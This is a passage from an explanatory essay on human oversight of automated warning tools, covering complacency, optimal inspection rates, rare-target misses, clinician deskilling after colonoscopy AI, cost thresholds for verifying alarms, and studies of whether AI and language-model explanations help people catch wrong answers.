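In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to how researchers drew conclusions from missed failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for aviation safety investigators, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

They point out that an operator with several tasks cannot watch everything continuously and must check each source of information from time to time. The less often a source shows a problem, the less often it is worth checking. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss a problem that appears and disappears between checks, so researchers can only show complacency by comparing how often people check with how often they should.

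A small example shows how to work out the second figure. Suppose that an alarm monitors a row of pumps, and that a technician with other work can also inspect them. An inspection takes c minutes of work. The alarm misses m faults an hour, and each of these does damage worth d minutes of work for every hour until the technician finds it. If the technician inspects the pumps every T hours, a missed fault lasts T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is:

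cost = c/T + m × d × T/2

Inspecting less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c / (m × d))

Suppose an inspection takes one minute and a fault wastes 200 minutes of work for every hour it lasts. If the alarm misses one fault every 100 hours, the best interval between the technician's pump inspections is one hour. If a better alarm misses only one fault every 10,000 hours, the best interval rises to 10 hours, and the average missed fault lasts five hours instead of half an hour.

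The technician has responded correctly to the better alarm, and the total work lost has dropped from 2 minutes per hour to 0.2. The justified number of inspections is proportional to the square root of the number of faults the alarm misses, so an alarm that misses a hundredth as many faults justifies a tenth as many inspections. But an investigator who counted only the faults found within 30 minutes would see the technician's detection rate fall from 50% to 5%, and might well diagnose complacency.

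By the same formula, a complacent technician who had the better alarm and inspected only every 40 hours would more than double the total time lost, to about 0.43 minutes per hour. An anxious technician who inspected every two and a half hours would lose just as much. Small errors matter little, since inspecting every 5 or 20 hours loses only 25% more time than inspecting at the best interval.

How often an operator should look changes when a fault can only be caught for a short time. In the simulation that Onnasch and colleagues used, an undetected malfunction disappeared after 10 seconds and counted as a miss. Looking at the gauges every 10 seconds would catch every malfunction, and looking every 20 seconds would catch half. Up to a rate of one look every 10 seconds, each additional look adds the same benefit, so the operator should look every 10 seconds if a look is worth the effort and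 never look if it isn't. The best behaviour can therefore be exactly the same for two tools with quite different miss rates.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also concluded that, in a simulation of this kind, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. It applied its model to earlier experimental data and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make monitoring worse as people get used to a reliable system. The article therefore argues that complacency probably did not cause the poor detection. That conclusion depends on how heavily the model penalizes looks and misses, and the participants may have weighed these differently.

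### Measuring the checks themselves

Onnasch and colleagues recorded where people looked as well as what they missed. In their study, 65 engineering students steered, managed fuel and watched four gauges for half an hour. One group had no alarm. The other four had an alarm that never gave a false warning but missed some of the 48 malfunctions. The last column of the table assumes that students dealt with every malfunction that set off the alarm.

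| Share of malfunctions the alarm detected | Malfunctions it missed per student | Share of those that students caught | Share of all malfunctions that both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 15 | 75% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 51% | 3.0% |

The third column appears to show growing complacency, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had 13 students, and the figure for the best alarm is based on only 39 malfunctions that the alarm missed. The last column shows that fewer malfunctions got past both the alarm and the student as the alarm improved, so a falling detection rate need not worry a designer.

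The eye-tracking data fit the idea that people adapt. Students with the two best alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more on steering, while those with the worst alarm watched the gauges about as much as students with no alarm. On average, students with the best alarm thought it detected 87% of malfunctions when it detected almost 94%, so overestimating the alarm doesn't explain why they looked at the gauges less.

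The students with good alarms may still have checked the gauges too little. They paid extra attention to steering, but this seems to have gained them nothing, since all five groups steered about equally accurately by the last ten minutes. They might have caught more malfunctions, without steering any worse, by shifting some of that attention back to the gauges. However, the students had no explicit scores to weigh against each other, and looking at the gauges less may have made the half hour less tiring.

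To show that operators check too little, a researcher needs a record of their checks, such as eye movements or mouse clicks, and the operators must know how often the tool misses and how much a miss matters. The researcher can then calculate the best checking rate in advance and compare it with the actual rate. A more direct test is to make half of the operators check more often. If their overall results improve, counting both their other work and how well they handle dangers, they had been checking too little.

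The experiment by Bahner and colleagues meets part of this standard because it recorded which readings participants opened before accepting a diagnosis. But it compared their checks with complete verification, which is the right benchmark only if checking every reading was worth the time.

### Why the remaining misses are hard to catch

Even an overseer who checks at the right rate may oversee a very good tool poorly. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. A better tool can make the remaining errors harder to detect and the overseer less able to detect them.

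First, the errors become rarer. The tool in the earlier example missed about 1 danger in every 19,000 silent cases, so an operator who double-checked 100 of those cases a day would find a missed danger about once every 190 working days. If the tool's hit rate rose from 95% to 99%, with the same false alarm rate, the operator would find one about every 950 working days.

People often miss things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who almost never find a target learn to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence before reporting one.

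The effect also occurs in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The clinic and the test session differed in other ways too, since people tend to try harder when they know researchers are testing them, but the difference in miss rates is still large for the same images.

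How much rarity affects the operator of a warning tool depends on whether the operator looks before or after the tool has filtered the cases. The German safety net does not make cancer rarer in the images a radiologist reads, because its alerts come after the reading. The radiologist may still read faster because the safety net is there, but that would be complacency, not an effect of rarity. An operator who looks only at cases the tool has passed encounters dangers much less often, and those that remain may be unusually hard to spot because the tool has removed the obvious ones.

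Bainbridge described how automation also makes the overseer less capable. She wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, where operators had gone from controlling the plant to supervising a computer that controlled it. Experienced operators adjust a process smoothly with few actions, but they lose this skill without practice. They also forget how the plant behaves, because knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators who only supervise the computer also lack a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When an alarm sounds after hours of silence, the overseer has to decide what to do without that preparation.

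Bainbridge also asks who notices when an alarm system stops working. Engineers install alarms because people cannot keep watch for rare abnormalities, but for the same reason people won't reliably notice a faulty alarm. She recommends "alarms on alarms" where necessary and argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. A signal like the green tick in Nairobi can make a breakdown obvious, but it cannot reveal a problem that a working tool has missed.

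A more reliable tool can be safer even if it makes its operator less attentive. If a tool misses 20 dangers in 100 and the operator catches 15 of those, 5 get through. If a better tool misses only 2, at most 2 get through, even if the operator catches nothing. Complacency does more harm when a mediocre tool replaces a good operator's attention. An operator who would find 80 dangers in 100 alone, but stops looking because of a tool that finds 70, misses 10 more than before.

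### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can analyze the video and mark the screen only when they detect a suspected growth. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of whether doctors who had used such a program became worse at finding adenomas without it.

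The study used records from four centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

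| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the software, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the software, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

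The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the drop. The last row shows that doctors found fewer adenomas with the software's help after its introduction than they had found without it before, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did far more examinations in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795 in the earlier three months, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

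Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors had not necessarily lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less thoroughly with their eyes or the camera, even when working without the software. A reminder might correct this complacency. Researchers could test whether the cause was lost skill or complacency by showing doctors recorded examinations and asking them to search carefully, or by tracking their eyes during unaided procedures.

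*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that long use of these systems erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. The paper cites reports that experienced software developers assume an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes automated tests. These shortcuts would explain why developers miss errors, but they do not show that developers have lost the ability to find them. The risk it describes for beginners is harder to dismiss, because someone who has always worked with an agent may never learn to find them. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983, when the supervisors of automated plants had learned by running plants manually but their successors would not.

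### Countermeasures

In the 1993 experiment, varying the tool's reliability kept people alert. Nobody should adopt this as a remedy, because a designer could do it only by making the tool worse some of the time.

In a simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants take over gauge monitoring from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than participants who had not taken over. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of periodically returning control to people as empirically well understood, and reproduces it in a computer model of human performance. The evidence covers sessions of an hour or two, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last in a job.

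**Inserted test cases** have the widest practical use. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners afterwards that it was a test. These tests make targets less rare and give screeners feedback, which they seldom get from real bags. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of trials with many targets and full feedback reduced misses in the periods that followed, when targets were rare.

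For a warning tool, the useful test is a danger for which the tool stays silent, because operators who see only tests that trigger a warning get no practice at looking for dangers the tool misses. However, Bainbridge argued that artificially increasing the rate of computer failure would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. She cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Telling operators immediately after each test that it was a test, as airports do, should limit the damage to trust.

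Tests also take up attention, as the pump example shows. Suppose the technician's employer simulates a missed fault every 100 hours and treats a slow response to it as seriously as a slow response to a real fault. The technician with the better alarm would then do best to inspect the pumps every hour instead of every ten. The technician would find real faults sooner, but the total loss from inspections and real faults would rise from 0.2 to about 1 minute of work per hour. The tests would make matters worse if the technician had already been checking at the right rate. They help if operators were checking too little or if the practice makes each check more effective.

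**Forced reviews** require the operator to examine some cases that the tool has passed. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes them for a system that filters cybersecurity alerts on a submarine. When the crew is busy, the system would handle more low-value alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest. The researchers recognise that the technician could learn to approve whatever the system does, so the system would keep every hidden alert for later audit and periodically make the technician review some. They have not tested the design.

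Random reviews, however, are a poor way to find missed dangers. If one silent case in 19,000 contains a danger, 1,000 random reviews have about a 5% chance of including one. Reviewing cases that came just below the warning threshold would find more. Reviews can also become a formality. Bainbridge noted that plants often made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers should therefore have to do something that requires examining the case, such as giving their own verdict before they see the tool's result.

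**Unaided practice** is the usual advice for preserving skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general diagnostic strategies instead of fixed responses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI agents rotate their overseers and preserve skills in a similar way, but do not test whether this works.

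In the Polish data, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, far more unaided practice than most workplaces would allow, yet their unaided results were worse than before. Either practice on nearly half of all cases was not enough to prevent the decline, or the decline had another cause. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work could show which explanation is right.

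Some operators want to practice manual control more than their employers want them to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

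## When operators can verify a warning

A warning points the operator to one patient, gauge or line of code, which a tool's silence does not do. If there is other evidence about that case, the operator can find out whether the warning is true instead of simply obeying or ignoring it.

Verifying a warning means checking it against evidence that does not come from the tool's own inference. For example, a nurse can verify a sepsis alert by examining the patient. Reading the risk score and the measurements that raised it shows the nurse how the tool reached its conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is right. Running the tool again does not verify the warning either, because it will probably repeat any mistake it made.

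An operator can verify a warning using evidence the tool also used, as long as the operator interprets it independently. For example, a radiologist who re-examines a marked region in the same image can find that the software misread the image, but not that someone filed it under the wrong patient's name.

### Five conditions

An operator can verify a warning only if the warning makes a specific claim, independent evidence is available, and the operator has the competence to read that evidence, attention to spare, and enough time to act afterwards. Each of the following cases lacks only one of these conditions.

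Suppose a hospital program flags a patient's record as "unusual" without giving details. The doctor has the full record, the training to read it and a free hour. If she finds nothing wrong, she still can't tell whether the alarm was false or she looked in the wrong place, because the warning contained no specific claim she could test. The German safety net avoids this problem by marking the suspicious region of the mammogram.

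A pilot who receives the in-flight icing alert mentioned earlier knows what ice would do and may have time to respond, but has no other instrument to consult.

A person who uses a coding agent may have plenty of evidence for checking a warning but be unable to read it. If the agent's guard pauses a command because it might delete customer records, the user has time to open both the command and the database. But a user who never learned the programming language can't tell what the command would do.

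Sometimes the evidence arrives too late. A doctor can easily order and interpret a blood culture, which can show whether a patient has bacteria in the blood. But the result usually takes a day or more, and a patient with sepsis may need treatment within hours.

The nurse in the earlier example could have verified any one of her 100 warnings a shift, but she did not have time to verify them all. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, report a similar problem in their flight simulation, where students with the least reliable alarm declined in relative performance on another task.

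Designers can make a tool's claims specific and put the evidence one click away. Operators' competence and spare attention depend more on their employer, and the time available to check a warning depends mostly on the danger.

### When a check is worth its cost

An operator who can verify a warning may still do better not to. As before, let p be the PPV, C the cost of a needless response, and L the loss that a prompt response to a true warning avoids. Two more quantities describe the check: k is the effort it takes, and D is the harm that the delay does when the warning is true. If the check always reveals the truth, the average cost of each choice is:

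act at once: (1 − p) × C

ignore: p × L

check first: k + p × D

The operator spends k on every check but suffers D only when the danger is real. Checking costs less than ignoring if p is above k/(L − D), and less than acting at once if p is below (C − k)/(C + D). The operator should therefore check when:

k / (L − D) < p < (C − k) / (C + D)

Below this range the operator should ignore the warning, and above it they should act without checking. Doctors have used a rule of this kind since *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived one for medical tests. A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", treats without a test if it is above a "test-treatment threshold", and orders the test only in between. These thresholds also allow for tests that are unreliable or risky.

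The earlier example had 509 warnings, of which about 9.5 were true on average, and a loss L 99 times as large as the loss from a needless response. Suppose a needless response wastes 20 minutes of work, so L is equivalent to 1,980 minutes. A check takes one minute, and the delay does harm equivalent to 100 minutes when the warning is true.

| Response to all 509 warnings | Calculation | Total cost in minutes |
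|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 499.5 × 20 | 9,990 |
| Ignore | 9.5 × 1,980 | 18,810 |
| Check first | 509 × 1 + 9.5 × 100 | 1,459 |

Checking is by far the best choice here, and it would remain the best for any PPV between about 0.05% and 16%. Even if the check led the operator to dismiss one true warning in ten, the time lost would rise only to about 3,245 minutes, a third of the time lost by obeying every warning.

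The best response to a warning can depend on how much harm delay causes. If that harm rose from 100 to about 1,000 minutes, checking would lose as many minutes as acting at once. If it rose to 1,980 minutes, so that D equalled L, the operator would finish the check too late to prevent the loss. Checking would then lose 19,319 minutes in total, 509 more than ignoring every warning.

This holds for any PPV and for any check that takes some effort. When D equals L, checking has an expected loss of k + pL, which is always more than the expected loss of pL from ignoring the warning. A larger D raises the expected loss from checking further. The operator then has to choose between acting and ignoring by the C/(C + L) rule, and in this example acting is the better choice. Operators face this choice in emergencies that leave no time to check.

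### The Berlin experiments

Manzey and colleagues tested how people use a chance to verify in four experiments with 256 students at the Technical University of Berlin. In a simulated chemical plant, containers passed a control station, where a red light signalled a faulty product and a green light a sound one. Students could send each container for rework or let it pass, and they gained or lost two points per container, as in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. Between containers, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and earned 1.5 points per correct order.

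The alarm also had the same hit rate (80%) and false alarm rate (40%) as in that experiment, and the researchers again varied only the share of faulty containers. This gave five groups with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41 across them. After the students had practised with feedback, the researchers showed them the alarm's true record, so not knowing its accuracy can't explain much of what they did next.

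In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the alarm. The table shows how they responded to red lights in the second of two blocks of 100 containers.

| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

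Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Under these rules, ignoring alarms was the best policy when fewer than half were right, and it left more time for orders. In a real plant, where a miss could be far worse than a needless response, the same behaviour could be disastrous.

In the second experiment, 80 new students could open the raw data, a heat image of the container that always showed whether the product was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Among the 32 students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3, nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second block.

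In the third experiment, students had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, which raised the time for a complete check to about 14 seconds. In the fourth, they went back to the shorter check but had another task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each group.

| Experiment | Time per check | Other tasks | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.3 | PPV 0.5 | PPV 0.7 | PPV 0.9 |
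|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (80 students) | About 8 s | Orders | Check | Check | Check | Check | Obey |
| 3 (60 students) | About 14 s | Orders | Check | Check | Check | Check | Obey |
| 4 (60 students) | About 8 s | Orders and coolant | Ignore | Check | Check | Obey | Obey |

When the check took longer, students checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern stayed the same, and only 3 of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. The extra task had a larger effect. Three of the 12 students with a PPV of 0.1 now ignored more than 90% of alarms, and those with a PPV of 0.7 mostly obeyed alarms without checking.

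The cost formula predicts this second change. With extra work to do, operators give up more for each second they spend checking, which raises k and narrows the range of PPVs at which checking is worthwhile from both ends. A longer check should have had a similar effect, but the students may have lost too little by it to be discouraged. Students in the third experiment sent 59.0 orders on average, about the same as the 58.8 in the first block of the second experiment.

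Workload also affected how often students checked green lights. In the second experiment, they checked almost none when the NPV was 0.98 but about 40% when it was 0.93. With the coolant task added, they checked only about 9% at the lower NPV. Even with an NPV of 0.72, when more than a quarter of green lights were wrong, students with the added task checked only about 30% of them.

In the second experiment, students with access to the data generally responded more accurately when alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1 and 95% when it was 0.3, but to only 82% when it was 0.7 and 87% when it was 0.9. Students with the least reliable alarms checked nearly all of them, while those with more reliable alarms obeyed many without checking and so reworked sound containers.

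### Whether the students checked too much

This checking took time from the other work. In the groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, students sent 60.5 orders per block in the second experiment, compared with 74.7 in the first. Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks at low PPVs "over-checking".

Judging by the points, this seems fair only for the lowest PPV. With 14 fewer orders, a student lost about 21 points per block. With a PPV of 0.1, only about 4 alarms per block were true, so a student who ignored them all would have lost about 16 points, slightly less than by checking. With a PPV of 0.3, the loss from ignoring them would have been about 58 points. The estimate is rough, because it compares different students and because they spent some of the lost time checking green lights, but it suggests that most of these students were right to check.

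Students were also less willing to risk a miss than to risk obeying a false alarm. An operator is equally uncertain at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, since nine alarms in ten are false at the first and true at the second. At 0.9, students usually obeyed without checking, which carried a 10% risk of needless rework. At 0.1, ignoring alarms would have carried a 10% risk of a miss, but students preferred to check, although both errors lost them the same number of points. The researchers suggest that students imagined misses to be worse in a chemical plant, or that people find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a machine than one made by ignoring it.

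An experiment with the blurred-digit task described earlier partly supports the first explanation. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) showed 72 students each image for one second and let them give up two points to see it for another three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look that settled the answer was worth taking whenever the risk of error was above 10%.

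Half of the students believed they were using an alarm system to screen for cancer, and the other half believed they were using a decision aid to sort two kinds of tissue. The cancer group took more second looks, even though the points were the same for both groups. The difference came mainly from students whose cues gave many false alarms. Students in both groups also checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when the two were equally accurate.

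If people check too many improbable alarms, a designer could try likelihood alarms, which use different signals to show how likely each alarm is to be true. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, combined such alarms with access to raw data, but found no advantage over on-off alarms when checks became more burdensome.

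In the Berlin experiments, students could always tell from the raw data whether an alarm was true, and responding took a couple of clicks. Red lights appeared several times a minute, so students had constant practice at checking. A doctor who receives a warning once a week and has to examine a patient for ten minutes to check it may behave differently. Still, people in the experiments with equally poor alarms mostly stopped ignoring them when they could find out which were true, so ignoring alarms need not be a lasting habit or a sign of carelessness.

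### Whether an explanation counts as a check

Many tools now give a reason with each warning, such as a list of the measurements that raised a risk score or a paragraph written by a language model. The reason can make the warning easier to verify if it leads the operator to evidence they can judge for themselves. It does not itself verify the warning, because it comes from the tool's own inference.

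*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a program that reports whether a maze has a route to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws the route, the person can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

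A drawn route can show that the program's answer is right, but not that it is wrong. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. A route to one exit also proves little if the program has to say which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

Explanations of how a program reached its answer often give people no comparable way to check it. Suppose a program wrongly classifies a hostile film review as positive and highlights the praise in its opening sentences. The praise is really there, so the explanation looks convincing, and a person has to read to the end of the review to discover the error. People may also reject a correct answer because they see that its explanation is bad.

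An explanation can therefore be faithful to the program's reasoning and still be useless to an operator. The thousands of numerical weights in a large model describe exactly how it reached its answer, but nobody can use them to check whether a patient has sepsis. An argument that the program constructed afterwards could be more useful if each step is easy to check, even though the argument played no part in the decision.

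The argument gives another reason why a tool with a very low PPV may be worth having. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images correctly 80% of the time and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and label the rest themselves. Their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If they accepted every answer from the AI, their accuracy would fall to 10%.

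To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Neither was true in 21 tasks, and both were true in five. In the remaining three, people and the AI did better together even though the explanations did not allow verification. But they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

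The match may be weaker evidence than it looks because the two researchers decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Knowing that an explanation had helped could have made it seem easier to check. In a stronger test, independent judges would rate how well each explanation allowed verification before anyone ran the experiment.

Their standard of success is also demanding, because an explanation can improve people's decisions without making the team better than the AI alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies to measure how much useful information each explanation added to what people already had. All three types of explanation helped people detect deceptive text. When people judged whether texts were positive or negative, explanations added little information and people improved little. On this account, an explanation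 can help even if it does not allow a full check, as long as it tells people something they did not know.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports more favourable results from a Siemens factory, a medical task and an inspection task with non-experts. People who saw explanations generally made better decisions than those who saw only the AI's output, and they overruled fewer of its correct decisions. But in the medical experiment, explanations did not significantly improve the disease detection rate. The factory result need not contradict Fok and Weld, because an explanation that shows where a defect might be lets a worker check that spot. The safety net's marked region could help a radiologist in the same way.

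### Explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer, so it is more important to know whether people can tell good justifications from bad ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

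| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference. The table only partly supports this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 2, so it seems to have contained some useful information, and it led to as many right judgments as the two-sided arguments did. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown two-sided arguments,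 which would matter more when a wrong answer is dangerous. With only 200 judgments per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

No group did much better than guessing. These people had the specific claim, an explanation and enough time, but lacked the competence to check the answer, and no type of explanation made up for that.

People do better when they can consult the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was correct.

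People with the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer. A model with neutral instructions might have misled people less. The AI had not written the paragraphs, so they were independent evidence, but a program had chosen them because they resembled the AI's answer. Irons and colleagues therefore suggest that people checking complex answers may need the whole source.

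Other studies also support giving people evidence rather than explanations, as long as they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that in some studies few people opened the sources they were given.

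*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that offered people both explanations and evidence. Everyone saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. The explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts, and their comments suggest they often used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. An explanation may therefore do less harm when people can easily check it against the evidence.

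Designers of warning tools need to measure directly whether explanations help operators tell true warnings from false ones, because people may like an explanation that makes their decisions worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, which is whether a justification helps people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. An equivalent test for a warning tool would show operators a mix of true and false warnings, with and without explanations, and compare how many of each they accept. If the explanations raise acceptance of both equally, they have only made the tool more persuasive.

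### What else an overseer needs

An operator who has verified a warning may still be unable to prevent the harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs four things to reduce a system's risks. The last column of the table gives cases in which someone knows a warning is true but lacks something else they need.

| Requirement | Meaning | What can go wrong after a successful check |
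|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or the effects it has | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | The overseer knows that the danger is real but not which response would help |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose any available action and carry it out | The overseer is too exhausted to respond properly |
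| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | The overseer stays silent to avoid trouble with a manager |

Verifying a warning contributes only to epistemic access, and only to part of it. A doctor who confirms that a patient has sepsis also needs to know which treatment is suitable. In Nairobi, some clinicians received a correct warning after the patient had gone to the pharmacy. Rereading the record would have confirmed the mistake, but it would not have brought the patient back to the clinician.

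Verification can also depend on the other requirements. An overseer whose attention has wandered during hours of uneventful monitoring may never start a check. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-control, and blame the design of the job when it is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. Intentions can also fail. Overseers who must write a report every time they overrule a system may accept an output they have good reason to doubt.

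Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they see it as a way of meeting the other requirements. A competent overseer is more likely to know what is happening, stay in control and use the available powers well. They also argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. By this standard, a hospital can't make a nurse responsible for a danger just by showing her a warning and the evidence for it, because she must also be able to do something about the danger.

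People who oversee a system seem to notice when they lack this power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had such a choice, and felt they knew less about the situation.

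## When operators cannot verify a warning

An operator may be able to respond to a warning but unable to check first whether it is true. This can happen for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Often the evidence is available, but the operator doesn't have time to read it before the harm would happen. Designers can make the tool warn earlier, although earlier predictions are usually less accurate. Otherwise the organisation has to choose the response beforehand and train people to carry it out quickly.

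In other cases, operators have no independent evidence to check a warning against. A pilot who gets an icing alert and has no other way to detect ice may learn nothing more by waiting. The remedy is another source of evidence, preferably one that works differently, because two sensors of the same design may fail in the same conditions.

Sometimes the operator cannot interpret the evidence, like the high school graduates who judged answers to engineering exam questions. More time or data would not have helped them much. An organisation can train its operators or send the warning to someone who can judge it, as hospitals do when they have pharmacists screen drug alerts.

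A warning may be a prediction that nobody can confirm until later, or ever. Suppose a program predicts that a patient will develop kidney injury, the doctor stops a drug, and the kidneys stay healthy. Either the warning was false or stopping the drug prevented the injury, and the patient's record looks the same in both cases.

A hospital can solve this problem only for groups of patients. It can first run the tool in shadow mode, recording its warnings without showing them to staff. Suppose that 30 of 100 flagged patients then develop kidney injury, but only 12 of 100 similar patients do so once doctors see the warnings. The warnings have apparently protected about 18 people, though nobody can tell which ones. Without the figure from shadow mode, the hospital would count 88 of the second 100 warnings as false alarms, including those that prevented an injury, and might switch the tool off.

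### Choosing a response in advance

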